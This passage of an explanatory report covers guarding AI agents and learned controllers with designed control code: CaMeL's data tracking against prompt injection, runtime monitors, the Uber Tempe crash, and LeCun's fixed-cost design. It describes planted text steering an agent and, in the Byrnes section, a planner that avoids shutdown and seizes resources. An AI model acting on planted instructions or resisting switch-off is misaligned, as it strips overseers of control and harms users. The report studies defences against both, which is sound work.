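| Its permitted actions never add up to harm | A definition of harm | Only for harms that someone has written as a rule |

Control code can enforce some properties of a whole series of actions, as the weekly limit shows, but it is hard to anticipate which ones will be needed. An agent that may cancel any single supply order could, over a month, leave a clinic without a drug. Control code can prevent this if someone has specified a minimum stock. Otherwise, each cancellation satisfies the policy, and the proof remains valid even if the clinic runs out.

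Moon and Varshney argue that the gravest failures of agents are boundary failures, such as sending confidential data to an outsider or making irreversible payments. Security specialists also value control over such actions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking by more than 20 experts in which permission frameworks for agents came third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. But a payment for goods that never arrived looks the same at the boundary as any other payment to an approved supplier, so the control code needs reliable information about the delivery to tell them apart.

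### Tracking where data came from

The origin of a value sometimes matters more than the value itself. Agents read emails and web pages, where an outsider can plant text that the model may treat as instructions. This is called prompt injection. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses it by recording where each piece of data came from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted material, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model processes the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values. The control code runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, it checks the tool, its arguments and their tags against a policy, then allows or denies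 the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to tell Bob about a meeting. The plan fetches messages from a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and sends the notice. Text planted in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never receives it. The text might change the address that the quarantined model returns, but that address is tagged as coming from an untrusted channel, so the control code can check the tag and the policy can refuse to use the address.

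CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a model checker that examines the whole plan before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it returns an example that the privileged model can use to repair the plan. CaMeL's guarantee is for a single agent, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it does not automatically carry over to agents that call other agents.

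CaMeL was published without a proof that its tracking is sound. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give one in *The LLMbda Calculus* for their own system, a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes or through exceptions that the programmer explicitly marks. The proof covers the same program that calls the model, which leaves less room for the running program to differ from the one that was verified.

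### Rules for agents

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), is a simpler approach that can be added to an existing agent. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop, to take a fixed action, or to have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider brings the learned component back into the safety decision.

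Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec rules on a simulated household robot, with instructions covering ten kinds of hazard. Without rules, the robot carried out 15% to 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of the categories. The rules stopped it from carrying out any. The team wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that AgentSpec can block hazards its users have foreseen. Finding the right rules is harder. In driving tests, handwritten rules prevented every violation, while rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did so in five of eight scenarios.

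### The cost in completed tasks

Enforcement also blocks some legitimate actions. The table compares the share of tasks agents completed with and without enforcement. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that tracks data across a series of requests. Its figures come from AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking and travel tasks. The rows can't be compared with each other because the tests differ too much.

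| System | Test | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPA* | AgentDojo tasks, no attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| ELBA (Zhou and colleagues) | AgentDojo's Slack tasks under simulated attack, four models | 67–76% | 40–48% |
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |

CaMeL also loses many tasks to its policy checks. Garby and colleagues report that turning the checks on halves the number of banking tasks it completes. One reason is that tags accumulate. Anything the agent computes from an untrusted value is also tagged as untrusted, so late in a long task the policy may block even ordinary steps. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how tags for sensitive data accumulate in the same way. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents slowed the spread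 of tags, but no arrangement of agents stopped it. They conclude that designers also need controlled ways to remove tags.

The measured benefit depends on the attacks used, and a fixed set of attacks is a weak test of a guarantee meant to cover attacks nobody has tried. In the *SPA* tests, only four of 949 attacks succeeded without data tracking and none succeeded with it, which seems a small benefit given that tracking reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making part of the agent obey the planted instructions. Between 16% and 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them in 2,940 runs.

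Better design can help an agent complete more tasks while policies are enforced. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Data tracking also saves work when a person would otherwise have to approve the agent's tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that data tracking cut approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 with no loss of completed tasks, because people had to review only the calls that failed a policy check.

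### The verifier tax

An August 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues describes one study with a more discouraging result. A verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. The survey calls this gap the "verifier tax" and treats it as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), supports a narrower conclusion. It covered 2,970 runs of airline and shop customer-service tasks, using two small open-weight models. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so the study did not test enforcement by designed code. The 94% figure comes from one model on the shop tasks, which it completed safely 0.0% of the time without a verifier and 0.6% of the time with one that had the shop's rules. Across both models and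 both kinds of task, safe completion ranged from 0.0% to 2.6% without a verifier and from 0.0% to 4.7% with one that had the rules. Safe completion was so rare without a verifier that adding one could hardly have reduced it. The study does establish that verifiers increase computation, since the designs with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

The verifier also did not make the shop agent much safer. The agent completed 21.2% of tasks in breach of the rules without it and 20.9% with it. The interception rate counts individual proposals, so it can be high even when most tasks end in a violation. The most common violation in the shop was using customer details the model had made up. Sah and colleagues propose that control code accept an identifier only if an earlier tool result contains it. This condition is boundary-enforceable, so engineers could prove that it holds for every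 model output.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", their lowest grade, because it comes from a single study in a narrow setting. They also describe Agent-C, a system with the opposite result. It restricts which words the model can choose while writing a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one blocked. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

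## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Control code can simply block an agent's dangerous request, but a fast-moving vehicle needs something that can take over. A runtime monitor is designed code that checks the running system and triggers a safe response when a condition fails. A backup controller is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over when the monitor triggers it. Engineers call the combination runtime assurance.

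The F-16 fighter has carried a runtime monitor and backup controller, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a 9g turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its response did not depend on why the pilot was flying towards the ground, so the same design can supervise a neural network in the pilot's place.

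### The Simplex architecture

The most common form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has three parts:

- The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network.
- The backup controller does less, but engineers have verified it. It may only brake to a standstill.
- The decision module reads the system's state, meaning its position, speed and whatever else determines how it will move. It then chooses which controller's command to carry out.

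The decision module must switch to the backup controller before a failure becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore has to check whether the system is in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues derive this set for a rover whose backup applies full brakes. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

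To state the theorem, let x be the state, and let next(x, u) be the state one step later if the system carries out command u. Let U be the set of unsafe states, b(x) the backup's command in state x, and R the recoverable set. Engineers have to prove two facts about R:

- R ∩ U = ∅, so no state in R is unsafe.
- If x ∈ R, then next(x, b(x)) ∈ R, so the backup never takes the system out of R.

At each step the main controller proposes a command m. The decision module carries it out if next(x, m) is in R, and otherwise uses b(x). The theorem is that a system that starts inside the recoverable set, and switches to the backup before it would leave, stays safe whatever the main controller does:

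x₀ ∈ R ⇒ xₜ ∈ R, and therefore xₜ ∉ U, for every step t and every sequence of proposals m₀, m₁, m₂, …

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in R. If the decision module accepts the proposal, the next state is in R, because the module has just checked that. If it rejects the proposal, the backup acts, and the next state is in R by the second fact. The system started in R, so it never leaves.

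Like the containment proofs for agents, this argument holds whatever the learned component does, but it requires that "next" describe how the real vehicle moves and that the decision module have the true state x.

### NASA's proofs for black-box controllers

A real monitor checks the state at intervals, and the system keeps moving between checks. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, include this delay in a version of the theorem that they proved with PVS, an interactive theorem prover. The group works at NASA's Langley Research Center. Its framework treats the main controller as a black box and leaves engineers three conditions to prove for their own system:

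1. The system starts safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup can already take over.
2. From any safe state, the main controller keeps the system safe until the next check. If the monitor's condition fails at that check, the backup can still take over.
3. From any state in which the backup can take over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Their example is a vehicle that starts at rest and must stop short of a wall. The proof's only assumption about the black box is that it never accelerates the vehicle harder than the brakes can slow it. While working on the proof, the group found that they also had to limit the time between checks to √(L/A), where L is the distance available and A is the greatest acceleration. With 80 metres and 5 m/s², the limit is 4 seconds. A vehicle that accelerates at full power for 4 seconds covers 40 metres and reaches 20 m/s, and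 it then needs the other 40 metres to stop.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues), the same group applied the method to drones and found similar limits. One drone flies under black-box control until another approaches head-on. The backup controller then moves it sideways until the two are a distance D apart. The time between checks must be less than √(2D/A), the time the drone takes to move a distance D sideways from rest at acceleration A. The paper also adds a rule for returning control to the black box. Slagel and colleagues do not try to address the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial system.

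### Checking each plan instead of verifying the backup

A verified backup controller can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one by having the decision module check a complete plan at every step.

The main controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate for a tenth of a second". An unverified backup planner extends it into a sequence that ends in a state where the system can stay safely forever, for example by adding "then brake to a standstill". The decision module simulates this sequence. If every state along it is safe, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If any state is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the new sequence and carries out the next command in the stored one. The system therefore always has a checked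 plan, provided it started with one, and it stays safe even if the main controller and the backup planner are both faulty.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It guarantees that the main controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe way to continue, the backup planner always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

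The design was tested on simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks flew the aircraft without the decision module, there was a collision. With the module, 15 aircraft crossed in a pattern resembling a roundabout and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The guarantee now depends on the module's internal simulation, which needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

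### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the backup stays in control permanently after it takes over. This is safe, but a rover that has braked for one obstacle never reaches its destination. Their version returns control to the network under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away, which keeps the two controllers from repeatedly swapping places. The decision module can simulate the network for some number of steps and hand back control only if it would not have to intervene again, or it can wait until the state is well inside the boundary.

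While the backup controller is active, the network continues to propose commands, and the system uses these unexecuted commands to retrain it. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum. In one, a guard replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for each unrecoverable command it proposed. The researchers ran each network from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained with penalties never produced an unrecoverable command, while those trained on the replacements produced one in every run, after about 15 of 500 steps on average.

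A good safety record with a guard in place is therefore weak evidence about the network itself. The pendulum never fell while the guard was correcting the network's commands, even though the network had not learned to balance it. To judge the network, an assessor also needs to know how often the guard corrected its commands.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching between two controllers can be rough. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car that intervenes only by braking at full force is unpleasant to ride in, and that frequent switching wears out machinery. They describe an alternative, a filter that replaces the main controller's command with the nearest safe one. It solves this problem many times a second:

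minimise ‖u − m‖² over all commands u that the vehicle can carry out,

subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

The second line is the barrier condition, as Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, define it. The symbols mean the following:

- m is the command the main controller wants, and u is the one the filter sends. ‖u − m‖ is the size of the difference.
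- B(x) is the barrier function, which measures how far state x is from the edge of the recoverable set. It is zero at the edge and negative in every unsafe state.
- f(x) + g(x)u is how fast the state changes. The f(x) part happens whatever the command, and g(x)u is the command's effect.
- ∇B(x) is the gradient of B. Multiplied by the rate of change of the state, it gives the rate at which B rises or falls.
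- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast B may fall, and at the edge B may not fall at all.

Take a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s², and ignore reaction time. It needs 40 metres to stop, so B can be the gap minus the stopping distance. If α(B) is simply B per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration as follows:

| Gap | B | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
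| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the gap is 80 metres, the filter changes nothing. At 60 metres it reduces the same command to zero, and it brakes harder as the gap shrinks further.

The barrier function was easy to find for this car, but it is difficult to find for systems with many variables, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as B. The guard then contains a learned component that needs its own proof. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the work by checking B only in the region the system could reach within a short time. At 100 points per variable, checking every combination for a system with six variables takes a trillion points, while checking along a single path takes about 100. Their monitor raises a warning before the system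 enters any region where B fails, as long as each check finishes before the next one is due.

### A guard inherits the errors of its sensors

All these designs act on the state that the sensors report. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. The monitor and brakes together take 0.5 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 5 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. It needs 50 metres to stop, so the monitor correctly triggers at a gap of 50 metres.

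Now suppose the sensing system reports a gap 10 metres longer than the true one. When the monitor receives a reading of 50 metres, the lorry is 40 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before it starts braking, which leaves 30 metres to stop. It hits the lorry at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, or 36 kilometres per hour, even though the monitor's logic is correct and the brakes work perfectly.

If the reported gap is too long by e metres, the car hits at √(2ae) m/s whatever its starting speed, where a is the braking deceleration in m/s², unless the error is so large that the brakes never act. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², even an error of 2.5 metres leads to an impact at 5 m/s.

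The designer could make the monitor trigger 10 metres earlier. The car would then stop in time if the error never exceeded 10 metres, but that limit depends on the sensing. If a neural network estimates the gap, work on the monitor cannot establish the limit. Phan and colleagues explicitly assume that their controllers have access to the full state, and they note that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone.

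The same dependence affects the failure rate. The network in the earlier calculation could cause up to one failure in 100 hours. For the system to fail no more than once in a billion hours, a guard could miss no more than one in ten million of the network's errors. If both use the same camera, low sun may mislead them together, and the guard may then miss nearly every error the network makes.

### The aviation standard for guarded functions

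ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published rules for runtime assurance in aircraft in 2017, as F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to any "complex function" not developed to normal aviation standards, such as a neural network or an automotive part whose source code is unavailable. The designer surrounds this function with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data. These parts must meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. The standard aims to let the manufacturer later improve the complex function with little recertification.

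The designer sets an inner limit, the trigger threshold, which activates a recovery function when crossed, and an outer limit beyond which the runtime assurance has failed. For a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 1.5 metres of the line, the trigger might be at 1 metre, which leaves half a metre for detection, switching and recovery. The standard requires the designer to account for every delay in that process.

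It also defines where the protection applies:

coverage = (conditions where some monitor works) ∩ (conditions where some recovery works)

If the monitor relies on GPS and the recovery action is to stop the aircraft, the coverage excludes places with poor GPS reception and places where a stationary aircraft is a hazard. The designer must ensure that the system is used only within its coverage.

ASTM addresses bad sensor data by restricting the monitor and recovery functions to "assured" data. The input manager can accept other data, but it has to check them first. A range check would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees but accept the incorrect 50-metre reading in the braking example, because 50 metres is an ordinary gap. Catching that error requires comparing the reading with an independent measurement.

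A monitor can also be too cautious, so ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. The requirements for the F-16 system, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers had test pilots dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system to intervene only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash. Robotaxi owners may also switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the car for no reason.

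ASTM further advises against using runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

### Monitors on the taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace built a guard to the 2017 edition of F3269 for Boeing's camera-steered aircraft. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
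|---|---|---|
| GPS | Estimates distance from the centreline from GPS velocity | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Estimates the distance from measured acceleration | If the other two are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the network's training data | To allow recovery after slowing or stopping |

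The guard responds with one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins used formal specifications to generate the code that selects the monitor and the response, with a proof that the code matches the specifications.

To test the guard, the team deliberately trained two versions of the network badly. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and the other was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The guard stepped in both times and, Cofer reports, kept the system safe. The team chose these cases as demonstrations, and Cofer gives no rates for interventions, missed dangers or unnecessary stops.

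In the slides, Cofer also questions the whole approach, asking whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, the backup is clearly easier to verify, because it only has to stop the aircraft. This is less clear for the monitors, because to catch the network's errors they have to locate the centreline, which is the network's own job. Where GPS is accurate, the aircraft could steer by it and might not need the network. Where GPS fails, the vision monitor also relies on a camera, so glare or dirt may make both it and the network fail. The monitors' task is easier in one respect, since they only need to detect errors large enough to matter.

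He and Schumann designed another guard for a version of the same system, also following F3269. Their monitor checks written rules about once a second. One rule is that the aircraft must not be right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than, say, ten seconds. Others are that the network's outputs must not freeze or jump about. The system may run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., because the network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m. and the aircraft's shadow caused it to make errors in the afternoon.

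Their design has two networks and can switch between them before using the backup. The first performs better overall, but the second tolerates dirt on the lens better, so the monitor selects the second when dirt appears in certain parts of the image. He and Schumann based the thresholds on simulated runs down the runway.

Several of these rules take the aircraft's position from the network. If the network reports that the aircraft is on the centreline when it is three metres to the right, the rule about drifting right does not trigger. The time-of-day rule avoids this problem because it uses a clock.

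### Guards over learned planners

Collins has also tested a guard over a network that plans a route rather than only estimating a position. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. The guard, which is runtime-assurance software, predicts where both routes would lead, checks the separation and selects one of them. The tests included an intentionally defective network. The guard gets the other aircraft's position from that aircraft's radio broadcasts, so it doesn't need a learned component to find the aircraft, but it does need the aircraft to be broadcasting. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, the abstract of a talk by Cofer, describes the work as a flight demonstration.

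Companies that supply carmakers use similar designs. NVIDIA offers driving software that pairs an end-to-end AI system, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, with a separate safety-certified system for perception and planning.

In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a learned model that generates the car's planned path and a separate onboard layer that verifies it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said Waymo uses this layer because even the best models still hallucinate and a car cannot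 simply retry after an error.

This resembles Simplex, with two differences. First, Waymo describes the validation layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning, so people designed the limits but not all of the checking. Second, the layer relies on learned perception. According to the 2025 Waymo document, the driving model produces a structured description of objects and roads that supports the validation, and signals for checking the path. If the model places a lorry 10 metres too far away and nothing else corrects the error, the layer may approve a path that hits the lorry.

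Neither Waymo document reports how often the layer rejects a path, rejects one needlessly, or misses a dangerous one. Waymo's crash record covers the planner and the layer together. A count of rejected paths per million miles would help outsiders judge how much of that record depends on the layer, and therefore how reliable the layer has to be.

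## Control code that relies on what the model reports

Designers often write safety rules using a word that only the learned component can apply, such as "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" or "reject any plan whose predicted harm exceeds t." Programmers can replace the network with a stand-in and test the braking rule completely with two tests, one in which the stand-in reports a pedestrian and one in which it doesn't. But in the running car, the code brakes when the real network *reports* a pedestrian, and these tests provide no evidence about when it will do so.

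Guards that share faulty sensing have the same problem with distances, but a distance has an agreed meaning, and engineers can check it with a tape measure. The label "pedestrian" is less definite. In a learned component, it may or may not include someone on a scooter or pushing a bicycle, depending on the training examples.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report sets out the designed rules in detail but describes the object classifier mainly by its outputs. It does note that such systems rely on machine learning.

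The system detected objects by laser scanner (lidar), radar and camera, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object and from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Four rules mattered in Tempe:

- When an object's label changed, the system ignored its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay where it was.
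- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along that lane.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal of crossing, although the system might predict a crossing from the person's speed if the label stayed the same.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
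| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to change the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the code suppressed braking for one second while the system verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

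The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was designed to brake at that point if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Because it could not, the design called only for a gradual slowdown and an audible alert, and ruled out braking hard to make the impact less severe. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

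The learned part made serious errors. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and it kept changing the label it gave her. But the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so it had a series of positions that showed something crossing the road. The designed code ignored the earlier positions each time the label changed.

A rough calculation suggests that the car could have stopped in time, even with every label wrong, if the code had kept the object's history and predicted the crossing by the time the label first became "bicycle". That was 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away and moving at 20 m/s. Braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

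By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and could not have stopped within those limits. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the limit of 5 m/s³ made the braking build up slowly. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, and the same calculation then gives an impact speed of about 23 mph. People had chosen both limits and could have reviewed them.

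These rules worked as Uber had designed them, so tests written from the specification would have passed. The fault was in the specification, which relied on stable labels but did not require them. Testers could have exposed this without a neural network by using a stand-in that reported an object moving steadily across the road while its label alternated. The situation was also foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks.

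Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with the emergency braking on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed its code to keep an object's history when the label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But it also labelled the woman a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not separate the effect of the new rules from that of the better labels. A stable pedestrian label might have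 been enough to avoid the collision even under the old rules.

### LeCun's fixed objective

Uber's path rules depended on four labels. A more general system would need rules about much broader concepts, such as harm. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a design for such systems. Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta. In this design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a learned world model predicts what each possible action would lead to. A cost module scores the predicted states, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, that total is

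C(ŝ₁) + C(ŝ₂) + … + C(ŝₙ) + V(ŝₙ)

Here ŝₜ is the state that the world model predicts t steps ahead. C is the intrinsic cost, which people design and which training cannot change. V is the critic, a learned component that estimates the costs after step n. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as examples of intrinsic costs.

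The argument for this design is that people decide what the system pursues. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If a designer leaves out any reward for gaining power, the system has no built-in drive to seek it, and LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence alone does not create one. Instruments can also measure several of the costs he suggests, including excessive force on a robot's body, dangerous heat and a low battery. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) kept the approach under the name "Objective-Driven AI" and again described planning as a search for actions that satisfy objectives.

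### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, asks what code should go into the intrinsic cost in LeCun's architecture. Byrnes, who works full time on how to design such costs, thinks the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem that LeCun's paper does not address.

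He objects to the costs that instruments can measure because they create unwanted incentives. Control code can read a battery's charge exactly. But if a capable planner has to keep the charge high, and its world model predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that take control of recharging away from people will score well. Removing the battery term would not be enough, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell also favours plans in which the planner secures resources and avoids being switched off.

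LeCun suggests social costs that penalize human pain and reward human joy. These raise the problem of reference because no instrument measures pain or joy. Byrnes tries to work out how a programmer could implement such costs. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" A neural network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The programmer would then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

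The "designed" module now contains a learned component, so making the module immutable also preserves that component's mistakes. Byrnes's example is a system that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin. The people are near the robot, feel pleasure and thank it, so the network might give the scene an excellent score. He does not say that a system would necessarily do this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind would be fairly likely.

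Planning makes a network's underestimates of harm more dangerous because it selects for them. Suppose the network badly underrates the harm in one plan out of 10,000, independently for each plan. The chance of such an error is one in 10,000 if the system considers a single plan, but about 63% if it compares 10,000 plans, and the search tends to choose an underrated plan because its predicted harm is low. The rule "reject any plan whose predicted harm exceeds t" has the same weakness, since an underrated plan's predicted harm can fall below t.

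Even a cost function based on an instrument depends on learned parts during planning. The instrument measures the present temperature, but the planner needs a future one, so the fixed limit applies to the world model's prediction. If the perception module keeps learning after the designers finalize the cost function, the meaning of its outputs may also change.

Byrnes acknowledges that he had to guess how the costs would work, because the paper describes them in a few phrases. He argues that researchers should settle whether a powerful system will care about people before they continue with the rest of the programme. A defender could reply that a vision paper leaves every component vague and that engineers will fill in the details later, but Byrnes thinks this question is too important to treat as a detail. He does not think building a system that cares about people is impossible, since human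 brains contain some mechanism that produces kindness.

Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might answer his objections. It also recommends studying the design as practice in finding flaws, even for people who do not expect it to work.

Neither side has a system of this kind to test, so both rely on argument. LeCun is right that fixed code cannot drift, and his case is strongest for limits that instruments can check when the system acts. Byrnes's point about reference seems correct for all other limits. A designer could try to tie the rule to a concept found in the network's internal activity, but someone would still have to show that it was the right concept.

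### Contracts at the interface

For a vehicle, engineers can reduce the problem by making the learned component report more than a bare label. In their agenda for assuring such systems, Zheng and colleagues use pedestrian detection as their example. A component that reports a pedestrian should also supply the evidence for the label, an estimate of its uncertainty, the place and time to which it applies, and the conditions under which it should be reliable. The contract also fixes the units, the coordinate system and the list of permitted labels. For a scene like the one in Tempe, with invented values, a report might contain:

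```
position     60 m ahead, 4 m left; each within 0.5 m (95%)
velocity     1.4 m/s to the right; within 0.3 m/s (95%)
class        bicycle 0.45, pedestrian 0.35, vehicle 0.05, unknown 0.15
valid for    0.2 seconds
conditions   dry road, street lighting, range under 80 m: all met
source       lidar
```

A car travelling at 20 m/s would cover the 60 metres in three seconds, and by then the object would have moved 4.2 metres to the right, into the car's path. The control code can work this out from the first two lines and start braking while the class is still uncertain. It needs the class only to refine the prediction, since a pedestrian, for example, can stop more suddenly than a vehicle.

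Zheng and colleagues want the component to report "unknown" or a degraded status when a sensor fails, when uncertainty is too high, or when conditions fall outside the contract. Uber's system already had a label for unknown objects, "other", but its control code assumed that these objects were stationary, which was the most convenient assumption but not the safest. So a useful contract must also specify how the control code responds to "unknown". In a car, the code might reduce speed and keep predicting the object's movement from its past positions.

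The agenda also lists consistency over time as a property a contract can require. A monitor could count how often an object's label changes and trigger a cautious response after, say, three changes in two seconds. In Tempe, such a monitor would have triggered that response well before the emergency, without having to identify the object.

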